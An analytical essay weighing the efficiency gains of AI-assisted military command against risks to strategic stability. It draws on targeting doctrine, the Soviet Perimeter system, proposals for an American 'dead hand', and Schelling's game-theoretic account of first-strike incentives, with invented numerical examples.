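# Do the efficiency gains of automated military command outweigh the instability it may cause?

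## What automated command is and what stability means

Automated military command is the use of machines, and increasingly of artificial intelligence, for part of command and control, the work by which commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and direct their forces. Decision-support systems are programs that process data to help a person decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Newer versions learn from data, pick out vehicles in satellite images, sift intercepted messages and, according to their sellers, write clear briefings. The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds.

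Supporters argue that automated command systems win battles, deter attacks and can give leaders more time to think. Critics argue that these systems give an advantage to whoever strikes first, spread mistakes faster than people can catch them, and raise the risk of a war that nobody wants.

### One image on its way through a headquarters

US Marine Corps doctrine describes command as air force colonel John Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Targeting has its own version, the targeting cycle or "kill chain". Its phases in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide* include target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. The 2018 edition of the Department of Defense's targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60*, which the Pentagon has since revised, has a shorter sequence for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track,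 target, engage.

In an invented example, a satellite photographs a wood beside a road, and a shape under the trees could be a missile launcher. Satellites, drones and radars collect far more than analysts can look at, so the machine first helps by picking this image out of thousands.

The next step is analysis, in which a vision model labels the shape as a launcher and other programs combine that label with intercepted radio traffic and residents' posts about lorries at night. Palantir says its MetaConstellation product combines sources in this way, raises an alert when conditions set by the user are met, and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues note that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

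*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches what an analyst would see during the options step. The target appears on a ranked list with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. The analyst asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft or missiles with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only what is already in position. The one munition available has a larger blast radius. Vendors and armed forces want this step to be very fast, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents built for it.

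Now the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the launcher escapes against the added danger to people nearby. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect automation to greatly speed up observing, orienting and acting, but expect deciding to still need judgement and experience. After the decision, software can turn it into orders, assign the aircraft and plan the route. After the strike, it can compare images from before and after, and the result, including any mistake, goes back to the start of the loop. If the shape was a logging lorry, every later step uses the wrong label, with a confidence figure attached, and an assessment program trained on similar images may well report that a launcher was destroyed.

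Decision time is the time left for human judgement after detection, analysis and execution are accounted for. Suppose a launcher will fire in an hour, analysis takes 40 minutes and the strike on it takes 15. The commander has five minutes to decide. Software that cuts analysis to ten minutes gives her 35. She can use the extra 30 minutes to check the image again, or she can still decide in five minutes and strike half an hour sooner. Much of the dispute about automated command is over which of these a headquarters under pressure will choose.

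### Advising a commander and acting for one

Everything in that example before the commander's choice is decision support, in which software analyses, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides. Delegation means letting a machine act without a person approving each action. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop the machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy classifies weapons mainly by this human role, with little regard to how sophisticated the technology is.

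Militaries have delegated some decisions to machines for years. In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though not human beings, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too large for a person to approve each interception, such as a salvo of thirty rockets.

People use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. The Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including those that an operator supervises. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) objects that people routinely treat semi-autonomous, supervised and fully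 autonomous weapons as one thing. The Pentagon also revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes present practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. Initiating an action is different from approving it, so a person could approve every strike that a machine proposes without initiating any of them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

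These rules mostly do not cover decision support. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not apply to software that nominates targets or ranks plans. They think this omission rests on the false assumption that advice leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choice before the person sees it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) would go further and treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would largely remove the boundary between weapons and decision support.

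The boundary still matters because, as Wood and colleagues mainly argue, a criticism of one military system often fails against another. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is a serious objection to a ranked target list. It has little force against a gun that shoots down rockets by itself, because no person is deciding whether to accept the gun's output. The complaint that no human chose the target applies to the gun but not, at least formally, to the list.

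A more autonomous system is not necessarily a greater danger to peace. A ship's gun that fires automatically acts only within a few kilometres and against things that are already attacking. A planning tool that recommends bombing another country's warning radars could start a much more serious conflict, even if a general signs every order.

### Stability and the fear of being second

Strategic stability, in the broad sense used here, is a condition in which no side feels pressed to start or escalate a war it does not want. Nuclear theorists use the term more narrowly. They usually mean that neither of two nuclear-armed adversaries has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis (crisis stability) or to expand its nuclear arms (arms-race stability). Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives this definition, and the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) starts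 from it. Governments use the term more loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) found that Russian officials also applied it to conventional forces, and that Chinese scholars doubted it fits two countries of unequal power.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the logic of crisis stability in 1960. If one side's missiles can destroy the other's before they are launched, striking first is an advantage. Each side knows this, and knows that the other does too, so a government that does not want war may attack because waiting looks worse. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 cities if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and the enemy strikes, and none if neither side strikes. It expects to lose fewer cities by striking first if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 60 per cent. If it would still lose 98 cities after striking first, that chance would have to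 be above 98 per cent.

The enemy's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, moves the figure from 60 to 98. States get this capability by hiding weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers, and Acton observes that every nuclear-armed state has one or the other. New nuclear powers tend to lack it at first. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force, describes the resulting "use-or-lose" pressure.

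Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are the satellites, radars, command posts and radio links that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Damage to them can frighten a government as much as damage to its missiles, because surviving missiles are useless if the launch order can't reach them. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts a warning that the political scientist Barry Posen gave in the 1980s about a conventional war in Europe. NATO would have had good military reasons to suppress Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet submarines. Moscow might then have found its early warning crippled and its retaliatory force shrinking, and might have used nuclear weapons while it still could. Posen was not writing about AI, but software that ranks targets by their value in the conventional battle could well put such a radar near the top, unless someone has recorded that the radar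 also helps warn of a nuclear attack.

Acton also distinguishes first-strike stability from crisis stability, whereas Pollack, in a 2017 talk, treats the terms as synonyms. For Acton, first-strike stability covers only the technical part of crisis stability, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Cold War analysts modelled this part because they could quantify it. They mostly left out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication, which were hard to quantify. Acton's distinction is more useful here because automated command changes advice and communication.

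Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build or field weapons quickly in case a rival does. Acton attributes arms-race instability to the same fear, acting over a longer period. A frightened state can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons forward within months (as Khrushchev did to Cuba in 1962), and build new ones over years. A ministry that rushes command software into service because it believes a rival is about to do so is under this kind of pressure, although no warhead is involved.

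Some strategists reject this whole framework because they think states go to war over politics, not because of the posture of their forces. Acton accepts that premise. The claim for stability is only that when relations have already broken down for some other reason, nobody should feel pressure to fire first.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* sorts escalation by how it comes about. Imagine two navies contesting a strait.

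- Deliberate escalation: the losing side mines its opponent's main port, knowing that this widens the war and hoping to gain by it.
- Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent nobody intended or foresaw. Planning software proposes moving every missile lorry out of barracks in one night to protect them, and the commander agrees. The other side takes the move for preparation to launch, and attacks.
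- Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act: a program classifies a ferry as a warship, and a missile sinks it.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the side taking it does not know it is crossing a limit. Knowing the opponent's limits helps prevent inadvertent steps, but those limits are hard to identify. Historians long believed that China entered the Korean War in 1950 because UN troops were nearing the Yalu river. Chinese records later suggested that the limit had been the 38th parallel, far to the south. Reliable equipment, training and clear rules for the forces help prevent accidents. These remedies can conflict, since a force on high alert to deter attack has more chances of an accident.

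Real events mix the types. RAND gives the example of a state that deliberately escalates because of a false report that the enemy has attacked. Such a case fits best with the accidents, because the warning system needs repair.

### Three gains, and losses that seldom show

Claims for automated command usually combine three benefits, which are speed, scale and better information. When the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents in June 2026, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised "faster access to better information". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who are critics, also write of processing information faster and at a greater scale than human analysts can.

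Speed is how quickly an army acts after detecting something, and its value depends largely on how fast the opponent is. Saved labour means that a given amount of work requires fewer people. Better decisions are choices that turn out right more often, given what anyone could have known: the right target, fewer bystanders killed, a plan that serves the purpose of the war. An army can gain any of these without the others. If five analysts now do the work of twenty in the same number of hours, the army has saved labour but gained no speed. It may assign the other fifteen to checking, which could improve decisions, or to producing four times as many targets, which could make them worse. An army can measure speed and labour from timings and staff numbers, but to measure the quality of its decisions, someone has to establish afterwards what the targets really were.

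The losses are harder still to observe. The side that bought the software gets the gains, and its headquarters can count them every day. An unwanted war would be rare and would harm both sides and their neighbours, so no single buyer has reason to weigh the full risk. There is also very little history to learn from. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without leaders' authorisation. Acton notes that no state has used nuclear weapons out of fear of an impending nuclear attack.

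That record offers some comfort, but less than it seems to. If each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 is treated as an independent trial, the absence of any such event is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of nearly 4 per cent. Almost all of those years also came before today's kind of software. And inadvertent escalation can happen even when leaders keep control of the decision. In the strait, both governments authorised everything their forces did.

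The evidence therefore comes in different kinds. Theory can explain how a danger would arise, and calculations can estimate how large it would have to be to cancel the gains. Recent wars can show what the software delivered, though mostly according to the armies that used it. Experiments can test how officers treat a machine's advice, and wargames can show what people choose in crises that no one has lived through. Case histories can show how real false alarms began and who stopped them, and government rules can show which uses states are prepared to give up.

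## Arguments that faster command is worth having

The belief that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd and his observe-orient-decide-act loop. Boyd flew F-86 Sabre jets in the Korean War and later tried to explain why they had done so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He concluded that Sabre pilots saw more from their cockpits and that powered controls let them switch sooner between manoeuvres. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was reacting to a position the Sabre had already left.

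Boyd later applied the idea to whole armies. Suppose one headquarters completes the loop in two hours and its opponent takes six. By the time the slower staff issues an order, the faster one has acted three times, and the order was written for a situation that no longer exists. Reports stop matching the plan. Subordinates wait for clarification or act on contradictory orders, and the commander starts to distrust everything she hears. The slower army may then collapse with most of its weapons intact. Horowitz (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, called the ambition to act faster than an opponent "machine speed".

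The main objection comes from Boyd's own work. He gave most weight to orienting, by which he meant using experience, training and new information to make sense of what one sees. In his last diagram of the loop, orientation shapes each of the other steps. A staff that misunderstands its enemy and completes the loop three times as fast makes three wrong moves in the time it would have taken to make one. Software could improve orientation if it shows a commander evidence against her current picture, but not if it only ranks targets sooner.

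Speeding up staff work also helps much only where staff work is the slow part. If planning takes three hours and a tank brigade needs twelve to reach its new position, cutting planning to one hour shortens the cycle from fifteen hours to thirteen. The gain is proportionally much larger for aircraft or drones already overhead. If the opponent buys similar software and speeds up its planning as much, neither side gains an advantage, and both commanders have less time to think than before.

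### Salvos too fast for people

The case for delegation is clearest in defence. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, describe how cruise missiles can fly low, use the terrain to hide from radar and arrive together from several directions. Suppose a ship's radar first detects such missiles as they come over the horizon, 27 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres a second. The crew has 90 seconds before they hit. If ten missiles are coming and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take 100 seconds. The ship therefore needs either a machine that fires by itself or an officer who approves the whole engagement at once. In both cases, a person no longer approves each shot and instead decides whether to switch the system on.

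An effective defence also gives the attacker less reason to attack. If an air force has 20 missiles and needs five hits to close an enemy runway, a defence that stops half of them still lets ten through. A defence that stops nine in ten lets through only two, and the attacker would have to fire 50 to expect five hits. A defending commander who expects her aircraft to survive the first salvo also has no need to launch them first. Automation that improves defence therefore reduces the pressure on both sides to strike first in a crisis.

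But missile defences can also protect a country that attacks first. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons and missile defences would together give the United States a first-strike advantage. To see why, suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and its opponent's defences can stop eight. If the country fires first, 92 get through, so the defences hardly matter. If the opponent strikes first and destroys 90, the same defences can stop all but two of the remaining ten.

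Defences that cover a whole country raise this problem, but short-range guns on a ship or an airbase do not. Russia has responded by developing weapons meant to get past missile defences, including the Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target. O'Brien points out that President Putin said so openly. Lowther and McGiffin cite some of the same weapons as the reason an American president may soon have too little time to respond. American missile defences therefore helped to produce the threat now used to argue for automating the other half of American nuclear command, the response to an attack.

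### A budget of minutes

Supporters also argue that machines can give leaders more decision time. The illustrative figures below also allow for an opponent who shortens the warning.

| Case | Warning (min) | Detection and analysis (min) | Execution (min) | Left to decide (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faster software | 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Faster software, faster enemy weapons | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
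| Old software, faster enemy weapons | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Critics can compare the second row with the third and point out that the opponent's faster weapons removed twice as much time as the software added. Supporters can compare the third row with the fourth and point out that the leader would have no time at all without the software. Both comparisons are correct, and which one is relevant depends on why the opponent built the faster weapons. If the opponent would have built them anyway, the software gives the leader five more minutes than she would otherwise have. If the opponent built them because of the software, for instance to regain the chance of a surprise attack, adopting it has left her with five minutes fewer than she started with.

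Actual warning times are also disputed. Lowther and McGiffin estimate about 30 minutes for a missile launched from land and 15 for one launched from a submarine, and think a president might have six minutes at most to decide. With only 15 minutes of warning, even the faster software in the table leaves no time for a decision, so the time would have to be saved in execution. O'Brien replies that Russia's new weapons have not changed warning times much. On a long flight, a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives leaders more time, although its target is unclear until late in the flight. Submarines could already launch cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War.

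This benefit may be better measured in days than in minutes. The supporters' best example comes from O'Brien, a critic of automated launch, who recounts how American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* in 1962, first loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the photographs together until January 1963. In the meantime, US commanders had planned to bomb and invade an island that, on this evidence, held nuclear weapons. Software that matched the photographs in October would have given President Kennedy days to reconsider, and it would have needed no authority over any weapon.

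*Introduction*, which opens a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies, makes a similar case for the present day, arguing that machine analysis can help leaders pick out important information and that surveillance from space can relieve some of the pressure to decide quickly. It also warns that many of these technologies shorten crises and increase the amount of data, and that people make worse decisions under intense time pressure. Leaders who gain time to decide may therefore be no better off if they also have much more data to review.

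Better warning can also lead a state to rely on it more. Under a launch-on-warning posture, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the attack lands. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains that this appeals to states because even vulnerable missiles can be used in retaliation, so no state has to fire first for fear of losing them. However, staffs must design their procedures to favour a quick response, and a false warning sets off the same sequence as a real one. Podvig concluded that upgrading Russia's early-warning system was more likely to raise the chance of an accident than to lower it. His finding concerns Russia's forces of twenty years ago, but it is a reason not to assume that faster or fuller warning is always safer.

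Leaders could also gain time without automating command. O'Brien suggests restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, adding mobile command posts, or sending submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, which contains sealed instructions for the captain to follow if the government is gone. These measures add hours rather than the minutes gained from software, and they avoid the risk of a software error in interpreting radar data.

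### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went furthest in automating retaliation. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) showed that the launches were a test of Perimeter, also called the "dead hand". His evidence came from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

1. In a crisis the general staff sends a message to a radio bunker. It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it enables the bunker to act alone.
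2. Equipment there watches for two things together: a break in communications with the general staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occur, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. Those rockets carry radios. They fly for about 30 minutes over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order, and the missiles below launch without any action by their crews.

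In the 1984 test, the radio rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, and its signal launched a silo-based missile that flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

There is a serious argument for Perimeter, Russia's system for retaliating after a nuclear attack even if its leaders are dead. Without it, a leader whose screens show an attack that may not be real has a reason to fire on doubtful evidence, because if she waits and the attack is real, she may die before giving any order, and her country will have lost its means of retaliation. With Perimeter switched on, she can wait, because the system retaliates without her if explosions follow and does nothing if the warning is false. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United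 States.

Sources disagree about how automatic the Soviet system was. Blair says that a small team in the bunker only had to carry out mechanical procedures. Hoffman calls the officers there a "human firewall" with criteria to apply, and reports a debate over whether they would have obeyed unthinkingly or stopped to deliberate. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains testimony that conflicts even more sharply. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Several other officials said that it was deployed, to be activated only in a crisis. The accounts agree that the system, whatever its final form, lay dormant until someone in authority switched it on. If Danilevich was right, the Soviets considered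 and rejected a fully automatic trigger even though they had the strongest motive of any country to build one.

The United States sought the same assurance by relying on human commanders. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those conditions closely resemble Perimeter's. An officer can doubt what she sees, but she can also act without permission. Blair wanted both systems dismantled.

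### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin considered three ways of coping with shorter warning of an attack: weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on road and rail vehicles; a policy of striking first on good intelligence; and placing American missiles close enough to adversaries to put them in the same danger. They found drawbacks in all three and added a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces.

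As Blair describes it, Perimeter reacts to nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight. This difference matters for stability because a false radar track could set off the American system but could not have set off Perimeter by itself. The Soviet design also let a living leader postpone her decision, while the American one would make the decision for her, on the assumption that she has no time.

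Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, who would then know that killing the president would gain nothing.

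The peacetime session is a good idea insofar as it lets presidents rehearse. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might make the largest decision in history in under ten minutes without ever having practised it. But a president can rehearse without connecting the results to a launch order. The automatic mode therefore needs a separate justification, and the arguments against it are strong.

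O'Brien's main reply is that the system's data may be unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but in Go the positions of the stones are never in doubt. Before a war, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to the sensors, and once fighting starts, the satellites and radio links that supply the system are among the first targets. People struggle with false or missing data, and O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better.

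Lowther and McGiffin's answer is redundancy, in which several algorithms of different design would have to agree before a result went forward, and a person would step in if they did not. The added safety depends on whether the algorithms fail independently. If three programs each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 trials and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together once in a billion. If a tenth of those errors have a common cause, such as a flaw in the simulated attacks on which all three were trained, they are wrong together about once in 10,000. There are no real nuclear attacks to train on, as Lowther and McGiffin partly concede when they write that nuclear war allows no learning by repetition. Calling in a person to settle disagreements also fits badly with a mode meant for cases when nobody has time.

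Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, favour using AI in supporting systems but not in the launch decision. They identified 99 American nuclear command, control and communications systems from open sources and judged, after interviewing experts, that about 39 per cent could use deep learning, mostly for tasks such as processing signals and carrying voice and data. If the same share applies to the highest estimate of the whole network, 93 systems or more could use it. They ask how errors would compound as one system feeds another. If each of 93 systems works correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, there is a 9 per cent chance that at least one is wrong at any given moment. Most such faults would be harmless, but a commander could not easily tell which ones were.

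A reply from CSIS granted that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about shrinking decision time but rejected their remedy. That seems the fairest conclusion, because the shortage of time is at least arguable, but survivable weapons would relieve it better than an automatic launch by letting a president wait for the facts. The danger from the Soviet precedent also persists. Analysts at RAND listed a false indication of attack from Russia's dead hand among three main scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear war.

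### Correcting tired and frightened people

Lowther and McGiffin also praise machines for weighing options in a "thoroughly unemotional manner". This is plainly right in part, because a program does not tire during a long battle or want revenge for a dead friend. Illness can also impair leaders. The officials whose testimony Burr and Savranskaya published describe Leonid Brezhnev as inactive after a massive stroke in January 1976, and he led a nuclear superpower for almost seven more years.

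One philosophical defence of using AI in decisions about going to war supports only advice, not automatic launch. Its premise is that commanders under pressure rely on intuition. Intuition often serves experts well, as when an experienced fire chief orders a crew out of a building before he can say what is wrong with the floor. But it develops through long practice with clear feedback, and almost nobody has had such practice in deciding whether to start a war. A commander may therefore look for evidence that supports her first plan, or judge a new crisis by the most vivid old one. Software could look for evidence against the plan, find less obvious precedents and work out the consequences of an option that the staff dismissed early, while the commander still makes the decision. The defence succeeds if she decides better with the software than alone, even if the software is no wiser than she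 is.

That is a reasonable standard, but it is hard to check whether a system meets it. Because wars are rare, commanders get little practice and programmers have few cases on which to train and test the adviser. The adviser is also trained on decisions made by the same biased people it is supposed to correct. A commander who has received good advice for years may stop checking it and gradually lose the skill to do so.

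Machines also lack some feelings that are worth having. According to Kirkus Reviews' account of Hoffman's history, Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, and pushed for a design in which computers would run the loop. Burr and Savranskaya retell a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to push a button, he trembled and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. It would be odd to call that reaction a bias. In 1983, a Soviet officer overruled a machine when he reported a satellite warning as a malfunction. So the claim that machines correct people holds best for fatigue, arithmetic and forgotten evidence, and worst for reluctance to kill.

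### How reliable, and against what opponent

The four arguments require very different levels of reliability. A headquarters whose software is right nine times in ten may still gain from a faster tempo if the tenth shell lands where it harms nobody. A ship can tolerate occasionally shooting at a flock of birds, provided that no airliner is nearby. Automatic retaliation has almost no such margin. If a system in automatic mode has one chance in 10,000 each day of mistaking something else for an attack, the risk over a 30-day crisis is about 0.3 per cent. That risk would be acceptable in almost any other machine, but here an error could kill tens of millions of people. The system must also fire reliably when an attack is real, or it deters nobody, and making it quicker to fire generally makes false alarms more likely.

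Supporters of faster command usually compare a faster army with the enemy as it is today, before it has bought the same software or built missiles to evade the new defences. The dead hand depends even more on the opponent's behaviour, because the opponent must believe the announcement that the system is on and leave its sensors alone. An adversary planning a conventional strike on American satellites, or a third country hoping to start a war between two others, would have new reasons to interfere with those sensors.

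Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in an interview translated in russiandefpolicy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* that Russia had modernised Perimeter. He also said that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of pre-emptive attack. Yesin had retired and was not announcing policy, but he knew the system well and did not think it made waiting safe. Lowther and McGiffin list missiles near an adversary's borders as a way to force negotiations, and they credit such pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The same deployment could therefore lead to a treaty or to a Russian decision to fire first.

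## Arguments that faster command makes war more likely

Most of the case against faster command rests on Schelling's account of crisis stability, in which a government that does not want war attacks because waiting looks worse. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked how far this danger could grow between two rational governments that both understand their predicament. He looked for a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of the other's fear turns a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

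### A game between two frightened governments

Two governments can each strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, it loses *a*, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back, and the other loses *b*. If both strike at the same moment, each loses *c*. A government loses most when it is struck first and least in a war when it strikes first, so *b* > *c* > *a*.

Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that the other will strike. Waiting costs that government *pb* on average, and striking costs (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Striking is the cheaper choice whenever *p* is above

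*a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

The table gives this threshold for four sets of invented losses.

| Case | Strike first (*a*) | Suffer the first blow (*b*) | Both strike (*c*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 80 | 67% |
| Faster attack | 20 | 140 | 80 | 25% |
| Better defence of the forces | 40 | 85 | 80 | 89% |
| Defence that also protects an attacker | 10 | 85 | 80 | 67% |

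In the starting case, a government strikes first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 67 per cent. If automated targeting lets whoever moves first destroy more of the enemy's weapons, a government loses less by striking first and more by being struck first, so the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If automation instead protects airfields and missile bases, the first blow does less damage and the threshold rises to 89 per cent. The last row covers country-wide missile defences, which can also stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike, and this cancels the whole improvement.

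Faster command can therefore make a first strike either more or less tempting, depending on whether it helps attack or defence more. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect small wars to speed up military competition in AI, but think the effect on the risk of war between great powers likewise depends partly on whether the new technology favours offence or defence.

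Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect automation to favour attack. Their main example is the swarm, a large group of small drones that coordinate with each other. Swarms could be cheap, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and approach from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. They admit that no single feature would change a government's calculations much, and that nobody yet knew how well jammers, lasers or nets would work against swarms. They make a good case that some automated weapons favour attack, but it does not extend to automation in general, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles belongs in the third row of the table.

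The game also has a peaceful outcome that speed does not remove. If each government is certain that the other will wait, both wait, even with a threshold of 25 per cent. But when the threshold is lower, it takes less doubt to end the peace, so a lower threshold matters most when relations are already bad.

Schelling's multiplier describes how that doubt grows. Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of risk it sees of the other side attacking adds half a point to that chance. Both chances settle at 20 per cent, the original 10 plus half of 20. If a faster enemy makes leaders more nervous, so that each point of perceived risk adds 0.8 of a point, both settle at 50 per cent. At 0.9, war becomes certain. No one knows the real figure for any pair of states, and Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of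 Strategic Stability* that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

### Launch on warning and authority given in advance

A government that fears a first strike can prepare to fire back very quickly, or arrange for someone to fire back if its leaders are dead, instead of attacking first. Horowitz explains that in a conventional war fought at machine speed, a country may fear losing so fast that its leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear makes launch on warning more attractive, along with pre-delegation, in which leaders give subordinates advance authority to fire. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a related warning from Horowitz that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat.

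Warnings may also become harder to interpret, as Klare (2020) explains in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*. Some new missiles can reach their targets in as little as five minutes, and a radar operator may be unable to tell whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Their likely targets include command posts and the kind of air-defence radars in Posen's warning about a war in Europe. The Pentagon planned to link Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its new command network for conventional forces, with its nuclear command systems. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the two "intertwined". Klare worries that data from a conventional battle could pass automatically into the nuclear warning system and raise its estimate of the threat.

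The threshold in the game also applies to a single alarm. If the alarm is real, firing at once brings a loss of *c* instead of *b*. If it is false, firing starts a war and brings a loss of *a*. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is one chance in 1,000 of a real attack, and that the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks but give a false alarm on one day in 100. An alarm is then real only about 9 per cent of the time, and a leader whose threshold is 25 per cent waits. If better software cuts false alarms to one day in 1,000, an alarm is real about half the time, so she fires, and about half of those times she starts a war by mistake. A leader whose threshold is 67 per cent would wait in both cases. More accurate warning can therefore be more dangerous for a government that already feels strong pressure to strike first, which is consistent with Podvig's doubts about improving Russia's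 early-warning system.

A country must also decide how sensitive to make its sensors. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. On a fixed budget, guarding against one error generally means accepting more of the other. A country that relies on launch on warning cannot risk missing a real attack, so it will probably accept more false alarms.

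Horowitz doubts that better surveillance would be enough to make a disarming strike possible, though he describes how drones could watch mobile missile launchers and how sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Even if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one survived. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, that falls to 39 per cent. A cautious attacker would plan on 95 per cent, but a frightened defender might assume 99, and Horowitz notes that perception influences a state's behaviour more than reality does.

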